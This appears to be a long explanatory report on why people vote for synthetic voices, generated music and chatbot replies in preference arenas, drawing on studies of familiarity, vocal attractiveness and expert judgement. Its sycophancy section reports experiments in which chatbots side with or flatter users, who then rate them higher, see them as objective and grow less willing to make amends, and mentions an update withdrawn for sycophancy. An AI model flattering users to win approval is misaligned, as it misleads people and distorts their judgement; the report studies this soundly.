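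How long people will listen matters too. A slow, very crisp reading suits a station announcement, but someone might find it tiresome in a ten-hour audiobook. Clarity also seems to matter most in the first moments. Reber and colleagues describe an experiment in which people found circles drawn in strong contrast prettier than those in weak contrast after a brief look, but not after ten seconds, when both kinds were easy to see. If voices work the same way, crisp sound will help a voice more in a clip of a few seconds than in a long one. But a voice, unlike a circle, may become more or less tiring over time, so somebody would need to test this with speech.

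### How liking changes with repeated hearing

People tend to like things more after encountering them several times, even if nothing else has changed. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. In *Listen, Learn, Like!*, participants preferred the melodies they had heard most often earlier in the experiment. According to fluency theory, people like a melody more as it becomes easier to take in. An older, compatible explanation is that people are wary of anything new and become less so when no harm follows.

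The usual theory is that growing familiarity raises liking at first, then boredom takes over and lowers it, so liking follows an upside-down U. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022) cite a review in *Discovery Dynamics* in which 50 of 57 studies of music fitted this pattern, but the review also counted studies that found only the rising or only the falling part of the curve. They also cite an analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles, which found an upside-down U overall but the reverse for sounds, with liking falling first and rising later. The pattern is therefore less certain for music than the count of 50 out of 57 suggests.

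How closely people listen to music seems to affect whether they get bored with it. In *Liking and memory for musical stimuli as a function of exposure* (2004), people who concentrated on realistic pieces of music liked them more after a few hearings but less after many. People who were attending to something else while the music played liked the pieces more as the number of hearings increased.

Madison and Schiölde (2017), in *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, gave 15 adults CDs of 40 unfamiliar instrumental pieces, each about a minute long, to take home. The participants listened to all the pieces once a day for roughly four weeks, mostly while cooking, driving or working. An experimenter collected ratings at the 1st, 10th, 19th and 28th hearings. Average liking kept rising for both simple and complex pieces. Four participants showed a slight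 decline towards the end, mostly for the simpler pieces, but none of the declines was statistically significant.

Madison and Schiölde argue that earlier studies found boredom because they repeated short or artificial pieces many times in one sitting. But their own study had no unrepeated pieces for comparison, since listeners heard every piece equally often, so some of the rise in ratings could have come from people rating more generously over time. The listeners also came from one researcher's circle of acquaintances and were keen enough on music to listen for 40 minutes a day.

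They also report that the pieces people liked least at first gained the most. Part of this gain is probably statistical, because a piece that gets an unusually low first rating by chance will tend to score higher next time. If some of it is real, a single early vote exaggerates the winner's lead, and the loser would catch up with repeated use.

Sguerra and colleagues studied listening behavior rather than stated preferences. They used a streaming service's data on 124 songs from seven newly released albums, and selected 125,000 users who had started at least one of the songs 40 times within two months. They measured interest by whether the user kept listening for at least 30 seconds. Interest rose over the first plays, peaked at about the twelfth and then declined. For 30 classic rock albums, which most users would already have known, interest only declined.

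The curve for the new songs is quite flat. The researchers' fitted equation puts the chance of listening for 30 seconds at

P = Φ(0.7952 + 0.0048x − 0.0002x²)

where x is the number of the play and Φ converts the result to a probability using the normal distribution. This gives about 79% on the second play, just under 80% on the twelfth and 75% on the fortieth. The equation doesn't fit the data exactly, so these figures are rough, but they describe fans who were nearly as willing to hear a song the fortieth time as the second. Most of these users probably were fans. Anyone who tired of a song after three plays and never returned is missing from the data, so the study can't show how often a good first impression fades.

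### Novelty and wear-out

The studies above offer little direct support for the idea that novelty wins votes. In Madison and Schiölde's study, people hearing a piece for the first time rated it higher if it resembled the music they usually listened to. Still, novelty is often suspected when a new system does well in an arena, and the explanation is plausible. A voice that laughs or hesitates in a way listeners have never heard from a machine may win votes because it is surprising, then lose that advantage once every system does it.

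Unfamiliar voices can also start at a disadvantage. *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* (Mohsenin and Munz, 2024) reports five experiments with 3,684 people, in which listeners rated products lower when the narrator's voice was neither clearly male nor clearly female. The best explanation was that people had little experience of such voices. If so, the gap in ratings should shrink as listeners get used to them, and people who vote at first hearing would underrate the voice.

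The evidence for wear-out is better, although it comes mainly from music and pictures. Sguerra and colleagues describe earlier research on streaming, in which people discovered a song, played it often and then waited longer and longer between plays. Reber and colleagues cite an experiment in which liking rose over the first nine exposures. By 27 exposures, liking had risen further if the repetition was hard to notice, but had fallen if it was obvious.

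Listeners may tire of a synthetic voice more slowly than of a song, because the voice usually reads something new each time, while a song repeats exactly. But the voice's manner does repeat. A sigh at the start of every answer would make the repetition obvious, and could become irritating long before an even delivery did. That sigh might also be why the voice won the vote, since it makes the voice sound less like a machine in a ten-second clip.

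An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose people are choosing a voice for an audiobook app. Voice A is striking, but people soon tire of it. Voice B is plain, and people come to like it slightly more over time. Their enjoyment of each voice, on a scale from 0 to 10, is as follows.

| | First hour | Each later hour | Total over 3 hours | Total over 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
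| Voice A | 8 | 6 | 20 | 62 |
| Voice B | 6 | 6.5 | 19 | 64.5 |

Everyone would vote for A in an arena, but would have been happier with B over a ten-hour book. If A leads by g in the first hour and trails by d in each later hour, B draws level after g/d later hours and leads after that. Here g is 2 and d is 0.5, so B draws level after four later hours, or five hours in all.

The voters in the example are right that Voice A is more enjoyable in the first hour, and a museum whose visitors hear a recorded guide only once should choose it. The arena's operators or readers make a mistake only if they treat the result as advice about long use. The example assumes that people's enjoyment changes enough to reverse their preference. With real voices, the gap might only narrow, or it might grow.

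### Testing preferences over time

None of the studies discussed here followed people from a first short hearing of a current AI voice, song or audiobook through weeks of use. The music studies come closest, but they used ordinary commercial recordings. Huo and colleagues tested people on short clips in a single session, so their results describe first impressions, as do the arenas' results.

A developer could run a fairly simple experiment to test whether people come to prefer a voice as they use it or tire of it. All participants first compare voices A and B. For the next month, a randomly chosen third use A in their reading app, another third use B, and the rest use neither. Everyone then compares the two voices again on new sentences. If familiarity helps, each voice will gain votes among its users relative to the group that used neither. If people tire of A but not B, A will lose votes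 among its users while B's votes hold steady among B's users.

Some participants will stop using the app before the month ends, and the developer should ask them to vote again too. Otherwise, a voice that drives away a third of its listeners could look like the favourite, because only the people who still liked it would vote.

The effect of clip length can be studied without waiting a month. An arena could play the same pair of voices for 5, 20 or 60 seconds, chosen at random, and compare the vote shares. It would use the same opening lines at every length, so that the wording doesn't affect the result, and require visitors to hear both clips to the end. If a voice wins at 5 seconds and loses at 60, its early lead depends on a first impression.

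## Attractive voices and agreeable tone

A listener may also vote for a voice because of its charm, meaning that she likes the person it seems to belong to, even if that person doesn't exist. Charm differs from ease of listening, since people can like a husky singer who is hard to follow and not warm to a station announcer who is clear. It also differs from the quality of what is said, since a charming voice can read out the wrong dose from a medicine label. Written replies can have charm too, when they sound friendly or take the reader's side.

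### How an attractive voice affects other judgements

The halo effect is the tendency for a good or bad impression of one quality to affect ratings of unrelated ones. For example, the students who watched the cold teacher disliked his accent. An attractive voice could likewise make a speaker seem more honest or better informed.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested this with science news in *Influence of strangers' vocal attractiveness on adolescents' epistemic trust* (2026). They recorded 66 people saying the same sentence, had 30 students rate the voices for attractiveness on a seven-point scale, and kept the three most and three least attractive voices of each sex. Each of these 12 readers recorded the same 12 one-sentence news summaries. A program chose one recording of each summary at random, using every reader once. Another 243 students, aged 12 to 22, rated how trustworthy the information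 sounded, also out of seven. From each rating, the researchers subtracted the average that other people had given the same sentence in writing.

Each extra point of attractiveness raised trust by 0.09 points. The most and least attractive readers were probably two to three points apart, so the difference in trust between them was about 0.2 points. This estimate is uncertain because each summary had only one reader and the analysis didn't allow for chance differences among the 12 pairings. Asking whether the information "sounds" trustworthy also invites people to judge the voice.

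In a second experiment, about half of 258 students solved 36 logic puzzles before they listened, and the rest picked their favourites from sets of photographs. The effect of attractiveness was 0.12 in the puzzle group and 0.23 in the photograph group. Zhu and colleagues conclude that analytical thinking weakens the halo. But the puzzle group's figure is close to the 0.09 from the first experiment, in which nobody did a task beforehand, so picking favourites may have strengthened the halo instead. If so, it would be unwise to ask an arena's visitors about accuracy just after they have chosen the voice they like.

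An attractive voice can also make people more willing to trust the speaker with money. In *The "beauty premium" effect of voice attractiveness of long speech sounds* (Shang and Liu, 2022), 64 students played an investment game with partners they knew only from two seconds of spoken vowels. In each round, the student either kept half a yuan or gave it to the partner, who returned one yuan or nothing. Students invested 66% of the time when the voice was attractive and 55% when it wasn't. The partners were fictional, and the researchers paired every voice equally with gains and losses, so a voice's attractiveness didn't predict whether the partner would return money. On average, students lost nothing by favoring attractive voices, because investing returned as much as keeping the money.

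How attractive a voice sounds depends partly on the listener. In *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025) found that people liked and trusted voices more when those voices resembled their own. Average-sounding voices had no such advantage, although fluency theory predicts one because average voices should be easy to process. An arena that plays everyone the same voices can't measure how much a listener would like a voice closer to their own.

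### Whether synthetic voices are attractive

In *Attractive synthetic voices*, Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri asked 75 people in the United States to rate eight voices. Four belonged to human actors and four were synthetic, and each said "Kids are talking by the door" in four emotional styles. The human voices averaged 4.28 out of 7 for attractiveness and the synthetic ones 3.45. The human voices also scored higher on how much listeners wanted to interact with the speaker, 4.10 to 3.49. All the clips had the same measured loudness, and the researchers didn't mention synthetic voices until listeners had finished rating.

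The team generated the synthetic voices in December 2022 with two commercial services. Four voices from four years ago are poor evidence about the systems in today's arenas, but the study's findings about listeners should stay relevant longer. Each person rated eight clips twice. For attractiveness, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was .71 between a person's own two ratings but only .18 between different people. Some listeners may have remembered their earlier answers, since the whole task took about 15 minutes. Still, the gap suggests that people have stable tastes that differ from person to person, much as Lavan and Sutherland found.

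Listeners rated voices as more attractive when they heard them as happy, and less attractive when they heard them as sad or angry. Happy readings tended to lose in the experiment by Huo and colleagues, but the results don't conflict, because those listeners were judging naturalness. The analysis here used the emotion each listener reported hearing, so the halo effect could also run the other way, with listeners more likely to call a voice happy because they like it.

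Newer voices did better in a related test from October 2024. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played 50 British listeners 40 human recordings and 40 voices invented by ElevenLabs's software. On a scale from 0 to 100, the invented voices averaged 57.9 for trustworthiness and the humans 53.8. The gap was much larger for dominance, where the invented voices averaged 58.1 and the humans 40.4. The researchers didn't ask about attractiveness, and they had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which may have made the human speakers sound less warm.

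The same listeners later sorted the voices into human and AI-generated. They labeled 81% of the human recordings as human, but only 41% of the invented voices. So they had put slightly more trust in the group of voices that sounded less human to them. TTS Arena asks which voice sounds more human, while Artificial Analysis asks which one listeners prefer. If listeners tend to prefer the voices they trust, the two sites could rank the same pair of voices in opposite orders.

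### A voice that divided the raters

Emotion and tone had the largest weight in VOICE-H's overall preferences (46%) and nearly the same weight (45%) in comparisons against the human recordings. This shows that delivery matters to raters. The question was whether the emotion matched the text, not whether the speaker was charming, though a rater who liked a speaker might well have answered it generously.

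Comments that called Sonic 3.5 "breathy" or "sexy" come closer to describing charm. Raters used such words for it nearly three times as often as for any other model. Askable Labs quotes one rater who complained of "the raunchy novel again" and felt that the speaker was reading erotica. Another said the voice had "good sex appeal" and thought this would be effective in real use.

These two raters seem to have noticed the same quality but disagreed about its value, so averaging their votes gives a score that reflects neither opinion. The first rater has the better case in this test, because Askable Labs asked for delivery that suited the text, and the texts were people's accounts of their own experiences. An advertiser choosing a voice for perfume commercials might agree with the second.

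For Cartesia's next version, Sonic 3.6, comments on breathiness fell from 3 to 0.9 per hundred comparisons in Askable Labs' second round. Sonic 3.6 is now just 3.5 points behind the leader, but the change in breathiness may not be the reason, since raters also praised how it handled hesitations.

Eleven v4, the leader, has a milder problem of the same kind. It lost 420 English comparisons, and 34 of the comments on those losses called it dramatic or over the top, while 6 called it flat. Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS has almost the same score, but its comments split evenly, with 13 of each. Making both voices more restrained would probably please some of Eleven v4's critics and lose votes for Gemini.

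### Replies that take the user's side

A chatbot in a text arena has no voice, but it can still charm users by agreeing with them. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how people respond to it, with 2,405 participants in the United States.

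In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person telling the story to be in the wrong. Each participant then read a single AI reply, which either defended that person or agreed with the forum. GPT-4o had defended the person in all four disputes, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) used its answers as the replies defending the person. They then had it rewrite each answer to reach the opposite verdict in the same style, using the forum members' arguments.

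In the third experiment, people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows, on seven-point scales, how much higher or lower people's answers were after an agreeing reply.

| Experiment | People | Quality of the reply | Would use it again | "I was in the right" | Willing to make amends |
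|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People rated the agreeing AI's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted its ability and integrity more. In the imagined disputes, they gave higher marks to the reply that the forum would have called wrong. The live chats had no outside verdict, so some of those users may have been in the right and the chatbot correct to agree with them.

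The first experiment also tested friendliness separately from agreement. Half the participants read a reply written in the tone of a close friend, and half read a machine-like version. Tone had no significant effect on how people rated the reply's quality or how much they felt they were in the right, so at least in these disputes, people were responding to the verdict and not to the friendly manner.

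These experiments compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral reply, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The gap could therefore come from disliking criticism as much as from liking flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral AI, which presented several points of view without taking sides. After discussing a personal problem, 391 people rated the agreeing AI 0.54 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for emotional support and 0.73 higher for making them feel valued. For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was a negligible 0.07.

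In another of their studies, which is closer to an arena vote, 500 people talked briefly with an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging AI, in random order and without labels, and chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The agreeing AI was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice. People thus chose the agreeing AI mostly for how the conversation felt, and their stated reasons fit the ratings from the other study.

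More flattery doesn't always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to flatter mildly and one to flatter heavily, while the fourth had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer to factual questions, the version told to prioritize accuracy was right 81.9% of the time, the one with no special instructions 59.6% and the heavy flatterer 8.7%.

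In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and in another, 198 people used one for feedback on two emails. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but didn't rate either flattering version above the ordinary model. The emails were about equally good with all four. With only about 50 people per version in each study, modest differences could have gone unnoticed.

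The ordinary model already sided with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, which may explain why extra flattery added nothing. This explanation would also reconcile the result with the one from Ibrahim and colleagues, whose neutral AI was instructed not to take sides and was probably less agreeable than an ordinary chatbot. If so, people reward agreement up to roughly the level they are used to, and penalise a chatbot that agrees less.

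Naveed and Fain also cite older research that found the preference data used to train chatbots sometimes favoured replies that agreed with the user over more truthful ones. That research concerned earlier models, and the experiments above are better evidence about raters because they varied agreement deliberately. Training on approval can make a chatbot more sycophantic, as happened with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

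### What a style adjustment can remove

Text arenas can correct for some kinds of surface appeal. LMArena, which runs the best-known one, introduced a ranking in 2024 that adjusts for the length of replies and for headings, bold text and lists. The method adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula, in the same way as the term for playing order. With length alone, it becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + βx)))

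Here x is the difference in length between the two replies divided by their combined length, and β is the advantage that goes with being longer. A computer estimates β and the scores together from the votes. This is possible because the difference in length between two models' replies varies from prompt to prompt. If A does best against B on the prompts where A's replies are unusually long, β comes out higher and A's adjusted score lower.

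Suppose A's replies run to 600 words and B's to 300, so x is one third, and A wins 55% of the votes. Without an adjustment, A leads by 35 Elo points. If β is 0.8, length accounts for 0.27 on the Bradley–Terry scale, or 46 points, so adjusting for it puts A about 11 points behind. A would be expected to win only about 48% of votes if the replies were equally long. Real rankings moved in the same way when LMArena first applied its adjustment. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

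The adjustment estimates how strongly length is associated with winning votes, which isn't always the effect of length. A longer reply may win because it answers a part of the question that the shorter one missed, and the formula then removes credit the model deserved. An experiment that padded replies without adding content would give a cleaner estimate, much as the wordier clips did for speech. The formula also applies the same β to every voter, although some people want long answers and others find them tedious.

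Correcting scores for length and formatting doesn't remove the effect of agreement and flattery, except where they coincide with longer replies. An arena could have an AI model label whether each reply agrees with the user, as Cheng and colleagues did to measure sycophancy in 11 chatbots, and add that label to the formula. But users are often right, so subtracting the average advantage of agreement would lower the score of a model that agrees only when it should, as well as the score of one that flatters. To distinguish between them, the arena would need prompts for which its operators knew whether the user was right.

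### When warmth is part of the product

Charm is much of what people pay for in some products. Someone listening to a novel may spend ten hours with the narrator, and the product succeeds if she enjoys that time. *Choice of Voices* evaluated 18 synthetic and three human voices for long listening, covering the listening experience as well as clarity and comprehension. No voice came first on all of these measures, so a narrator who is pleasant to hear may not be the one whose listeners understand the most.

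It makes even more sense to judge a companion chatbot on warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people discuss personal matters with an assigned AI every other day for three weeks, or join a group that used none. People assigned an agreeing AI felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful than people assigned a neutral one. People can tire of a song, but those with the agreeing AI felt more understood as the weeks went on, even though it kept no memory of earlier chats.

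The agreeing AI may have made people less satisfied with their real social lives. By the end, its users rated that satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had preregistered the measure only as exploratory. Still, someone choosing a companion after a five-minute trial could not take any such effect into account.

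A tutor must encourage a pupil enough that she keeps trying, and must also tell her when an answer is wrong. A tutor can do both by delivering an unwelcome verdict kindly, as the friendly but disapproving replies in Cheng and colleagues' first experiment did. Developers should therefore measure warmth and agreement separately, because a single vote for the "better" tutor combines them.

### Evidence that charm misleads

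Charm misleads a rater when it changes her answer to a question about something else, or when she wouldn't want it to count if she knew about it. A rater who votes for a voice simply because she likes it isn't being misled. An experimenter could test for the first problem by having a charming voice and a plain one read the same medicine labels, with the wrong dose in half the recordings, while listeners check them against the printed label. If listeners miss more errors when the charming voice reads, its charm is making them less accurate. They have good reason to choose it if they catch just as many errors and still prefer it.

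Testing for the second problem requires telling people what influenced their ratings and then asking them to rate again. Cheng and colleagues found that people described the agreeing AI as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disagreeing one. Many apparently believed they were getting an independent opinion, although the researchers had fixed the AI's stance before the conversation began. This is the best evidence here that agreeable replies mislead people as well as please them. After the live chats, the researchers told all participants which version they had used. If they had then asked for the quality ratings again, they could have seen how much of the agreeing chatbot's advantage remained. People who had only wanted some sympathy would have had little reason to change their answers.

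Later results can show whether pupils were right to prefer a warm tutor. A school could randomly assign pupils to a warm or a plain version that gives the same corrections, then compare how long they keep practising and how they do on a test a month later. If the warm tutor's pupils practise more and learn at least as much, their preference was sound. If they enjoy the lessons more but learn less, a vote after the first lesson would have picked the wrong tutor.

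## Votes compared with other measures of quality

Researchers have compared votes on voices or songs with human recordings, experts' opinions, error counts and listening figures, but few have checked them against later results. Each comparison concerns a different sense of quality, so votes can agree with one measure and not another.

### Why the human speakers came ninth

In VOICE-H, raters ranked the real speakers ninth of 18, below eight synthetic voices, seven of which were clearly ahead. This ranking measures popularity. Raters may prefer polish to authenticity, or the recordings may have been poor examples of human speech.

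Raters disliked poor sound. Askable Labs counted 458 complaints about recording quality, including muffled voices, crackle, echo, traffic and crying babies. Of these, 180 concerned the human clips, about twice the rate of the next worst entry. The human clips lost 138 of those 180 comparisons, but this explains only part of their ranking. Winning half of the 180 would have raised their share of wins across all of their roughly 1,700 comparisons by about 3 percentage points, or about 20 Elo points near the middle of the table. The four leaders were probably further ahead than that, because their 95% intervals don't overlap with the human clips' interval. Other raters may have marked the clips down for poor sound without mentioning it.

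Raters also objected to how the people spoke. The human clips lost 69 of the 87 comparisons in which raters criticised their emotional delivery, and 70 of the 98 in which raters criticised their hesitations. Askable Labs attributes the complaints about emotion partly to the matter-of-fact tone of the interviews, which an AI conducted, and plans to use more natural conversations.

The human clips had the third-lowest accuracy score of the 18, even though the transcripts came from those same recordings. Unless a transcript was wrong, the speaker had said the right words. Raters were probably reacting to indistinct sound, unfamiliar accents or muddled phrasing, so their accuracy marks are not a count of errors.

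In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) took 120 short replies that trained actors had improvised as customer-service agents, and had six commercial systems read the same words. They passed every clip through a simulated phone line to even out the sound quality. In the comparison with actors, 199 listeners heard the customer's previous turn, then the same reply from an actor and from a system. Half the listeners said which agent sounded more like a real person, and they chose the system 19% of the time. The other half said which agent they would rather talk to, and they chose the system 36% of the time.

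Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 did best on the second question, at 49%, level with the actors. In VOICE-H, the same system finished clearly above the human recordings. The humans' poor result there is therefore probably due largely to the recordings, and doesn't show a general preference for synthetic speech. The two tests differ in other ways, though. A phone line removes high frequencies, which may hide some faults in synthetic speech, and a polite service reply gives a speaker less to express than a personal story does.

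Both groups heard the same pairs, so the gap between 19% and 36% indicates that some listeners would rather talk to an agent that sounds less human. The question also changed how the systems ranked against one another. Listeners had a 68% chance of choosing Rime's system over an average one when asked which sounded more human, but a 49% chance when asked which they would rather talk to. For Google's system, the chance rose from 33% to 49%. Arenas that ask different questions can therefore produce different rankings without either being wrong. Girard and colleagues also gave each system eight voices and found that voices within a system differed about three-quarters as much as the systems did. If an arena plays only one voice per system, its ranking therefore depends partly on which voices were chosen.

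Polish can also be a real advantage. AIP Publishing (2026) describes a British study in which voice clones were easier to understand than human voices in noisy surroundings. A station could therefore have a practical reason to choose a clone for its announcements.

### AI narrators and human narrators

Reports in July 2026 that listeners rated AI audiobook narration above human narration were based on a survey by Edison Research at SSRS. According to SSRS's *Surprise, Many People Prefer AI Audiobooks, New Study Finds*, the AI audiobook company Spoken commissioned the survey, which covered 1,005 fiction listeners in May. Each person heard excerpts from only one version of a science-fiction thriller, so no one chose between the AI and human narration.

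Spoken's announcement, *In Largest Study of Its Kind*, reports that the AI version led 61% to 53% for overall favourability, 66% to 60% for quality of narration and 58% to 49% for engagement. With about 500 people in each group, chance could produce a gap of about 6 points, so the lead in favourability is probably real and the lead in quality is borderline.

But the AI version used a different voice for each character, while the human version had a single narrator, so listeners may just have preferred a cast. The human narrator scored higher on passages without several characters, which supports this explanation. To separate the effect of AI narration from the effect of a cast, Edison would also have needed to test a human cast and a single AI narrator. After learning how the narration was made, 46% of the AI group and 49% of the human group said they would buy such an audiobook, a difference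 that could easily be due to chance.

*Who cares about artificial intelligence?* (Ahrens-Schwabe, Kosch and colleagues, 2026) compared AI voices with professional voice actors on literary excerpts. Audiobook listeners' ratings of the two differed very little, whether or not the excerpt contained direct speech. This peer-reviewed experiment is better evidence than the commissioned survey. It suggests that AI narration of an excerpt is about as good as a professional's, rather than better. Neither study tested a whole book.

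### Real tracks and generated tracks

Solak, Grötschla and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test for music, known as AIME, in *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*. They compared every pair of 13 sources, 12 generators and a set of real tracks, on 100 prompts, for a total of 7,800 comparisons. For each pair of clips, they asked which one people preferred and which better matched the prompt, and they collected 15,600 answers from more than 2,500 participants. Two versions of Suno and one of Udio ranked above the real tracks on preference.

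Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TuneJury*, later used this data to train a model that predicts votes. In the tenth of the data that they held back for testing, the real tracks won about 59% of their comparisons and the two Suno versions won 67% to 69%. The 59% is less precise than the size of AIME suggests, because it comes from roughly 240 comparisons, which gives a range of about 53% to 65%. It also combines answers about preference with answers about the prompt, and averages results against 12 opponents, some much weaker than Suno.

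The clips and prompts put real music at a disadvantage. Each clip lasted ten seconds and had no vocals, and for longer tracks the researchers picked the ten seconds with the highest average energy. A clip like that can't show how a piece builds slowly over four minutes. Each prompt was just three tags, such as "electronic, ambient, experimental". The generators made music to fit the tags, whereas the musicians had written whatever they liked and the tags were catalogue labels on their tracks.

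The real tracks came from MTG-Jamendo, a collection of freely licensed music. Kim, Lee and colleagues call it mostly amateur in one place and a professional catalogue in another, so it's unclear what standard of human music Suno beat. The raters were fluent English speakers aged 18 to 34 who used streaming services, and each gave only three preference votes. AIME shows that the best generators of 2024 could make ten-second instrumental clips that young listeners liked more than equally long clips of little-known real tracks, but not that these listeners preferred generated songs.

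Similarly, in a later arena from *Melody or Machine* (2025), songs from the generators Udio and Riffusion ranked above human songs for perceived realism. But the choice of songs mattered a lot. Suno songs that the researchers collected scored 1,014 points, while Suno songs from an older benchmark scored 902. By the usual formula, the newer set would win about 66% of votes against the older one.

In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) asked people to pick out the AI song from a pair. They did so more reliably when the two songs were similar. When two songs share only a few tags, differences in tune or style may distract listeners from how each was made.

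In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2025) matched the tracks more closely by giving a composer and Suno the same two briefs, one for calming music and one for upbeat music. Their 152 participants heard a minute of each track. Overall, participants preferred the AI music 51.2% of the time and the human music 43.1%. But when asked which track better conveyed the intended emotion, they chose the human music 58.9% of the time and the AI music 33.9%.

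That second question is about whether the music does its job, and listeners could answer it very differently from the first. Among people who heard the upbeat tracks without labels, 39% preferred the AI track but only 12% thought it more effective. A wellness app that chose its music by preference votes could therefore end up with tracks that its users consider less effective. But the study used only one human and one AI track for each mood, so the result may reflect those four tracks more than AI music in general. One of the researchers also worked for the company that made the human tracks.

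### Musicians and the public

None of the music studies discussed here had professional musicians and ordinary listeners judge the same generated songs. Two of the TuneJury researchers came closest when they judged 30 pairs from Music Arena without seeing the votes. One agreed with the original vote on 19 pairs and the other on 21, but they agreed with each other on 26. People who work on music may share standards that the public doesn't. The difference could also arise because the original voters had usually written the requests and knew what they wanted. Thirty pairs are too few to tell.

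Indirect evidence suggests that professional musicians' and the public's preferences overlap. A model trained on professional musicians' ratings of other songs picked the winner in 73.9% of 1,340 Music Arena pairs, compared with 71.9% for TuneJury, which learned mostly from the public's votes. If the two groups had very different preferences, the musicians' ratings should have been a much worse guide. Both models probably succeed mainly on pairs where one track is plainly better, so these results are weak evidence about whether the groups agree on close calls.

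Combining votes from experts and the public in one total can hide disagreement between them. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports that readers preferred AI prose to human prose for quality in 49% to 92% of judgements, depending on which of 30 authors was being imitated. For each author, 63 of the 72 judgements came from general readers and 9 from people with graduate training in writing. If all the general readers had chosen the AI text and all the trained readers had chosen the human text, the total would still have been 87.5% for AI.

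### What blind violin tests show about experts

Experts are a useful check on votes only if their preferences are consistent and based on what they hear. Blind tests of violins offer some evidence on both points, because players have long believed that old Italian violins, especially those by Antonio Stradivari, sound better than new ones.

In the first of these tests, 21 violinists compared three new violins with two Stradivaris and a Guarneri, according to the magazine The Strad. In the second, reported in *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins*, ten soloists chose among 12 instruments. In each test, the most popular violin was a new one, and the players couldn't reliably tell old violins from new ones.

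*Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins* (Fritz, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) reports which violin each of ten soloists thought could best replace their own on a tour. Six chose a new violin and four an old one. The favourite received four votes, a Stradivari three, and three other violins one each. No violin won a majority, even though the soloists were among the best judges available and had two 75-minute sessions to decide.

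The researchers then tested listeners in two concert halls. Soloists wearing darkened goggles played from behind a screen, and each pair of violins contained a new one and a Stradivari. In Paris, 55 experienced listeners judged which violin projected better, meaning which they could hear better from their seats. They heard each pair in the order A, B, A, B, so that each violin came both before and after the other. In New York, 82 listeners judged projection and also chose which violin they preferred. Listeners in both halls thought the new violins projected better, and the New York listeners preferred them. Pacific Standard's *Debunking the Myth of the Miraculous Stradivarius* reports that the Paris audience also guessed whether seven other violins were old or new, and was right on 122 of 273 guesses, slightly worse than chance.

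These tests show that experts can be wrong about a sound when they know what produced it. A panel of musicians who know which song is AI-generated would therefore be a poor check on a blind public vote. The tests don't show that experts hear badly. In Paris, musicians, violin makers and acousticians gave much the same answers about projection, a specific question about what they could hear.

Players are also not very consistent. In *Effect of Bow Camber and Mass Distribution on Violinists' Preferences and Performance*, violinists unknowingly rated the same bow twice, and their two overall scores differed by an average of 1.4 points out of 10. The average scores for three differently curved bows differed by at most 0.7 points. A single rating from one violinist, even a skilled one, would therefore be a poor way to choose between the bows.

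Players may agree more about what they dislike than about what they like. *Investigating the Role of Auditory and Tactile Modalities in Violin Quality Evaluation* had 20 violinists rank five violins. Under normal playing conditions, three violins were the favourites of seven, six and five players, but 12 players put the same violin last, when chance would predict four. In the other two conditions, only two and six players put that violin last, and the researchers saw no clear consensus on the best or worst violin in any condition. If the result under normal conditions holds up, it makes sense to use experts to reject poor candidates and explain their faults, and to be more cautious about which of the good ones they like best.

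### How much errors cost a voice

Errors are the easiest way to test whether people vote for clips with fewer faults. As described earlier, VOICE-H raters usually held wrong or missing words against a voice (78% of mentions) but excused nearly half of the mispronunciations they mentioned. They excused errors most often in human clips, sometimes remarking that garbled speech sounded real. These figures cover only the errors raters mentioned.

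Frequent errors lower a model's ranking. Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.1 Flash drew 2.2 accuracy complaints per hundred appearances in English and 15.1 in French. It ranked fifth of 17 models in English and twelfth of 14 in French. Complaints about the character of its voice also more than doubled from English to French, so errors were not the only cause of the drop.

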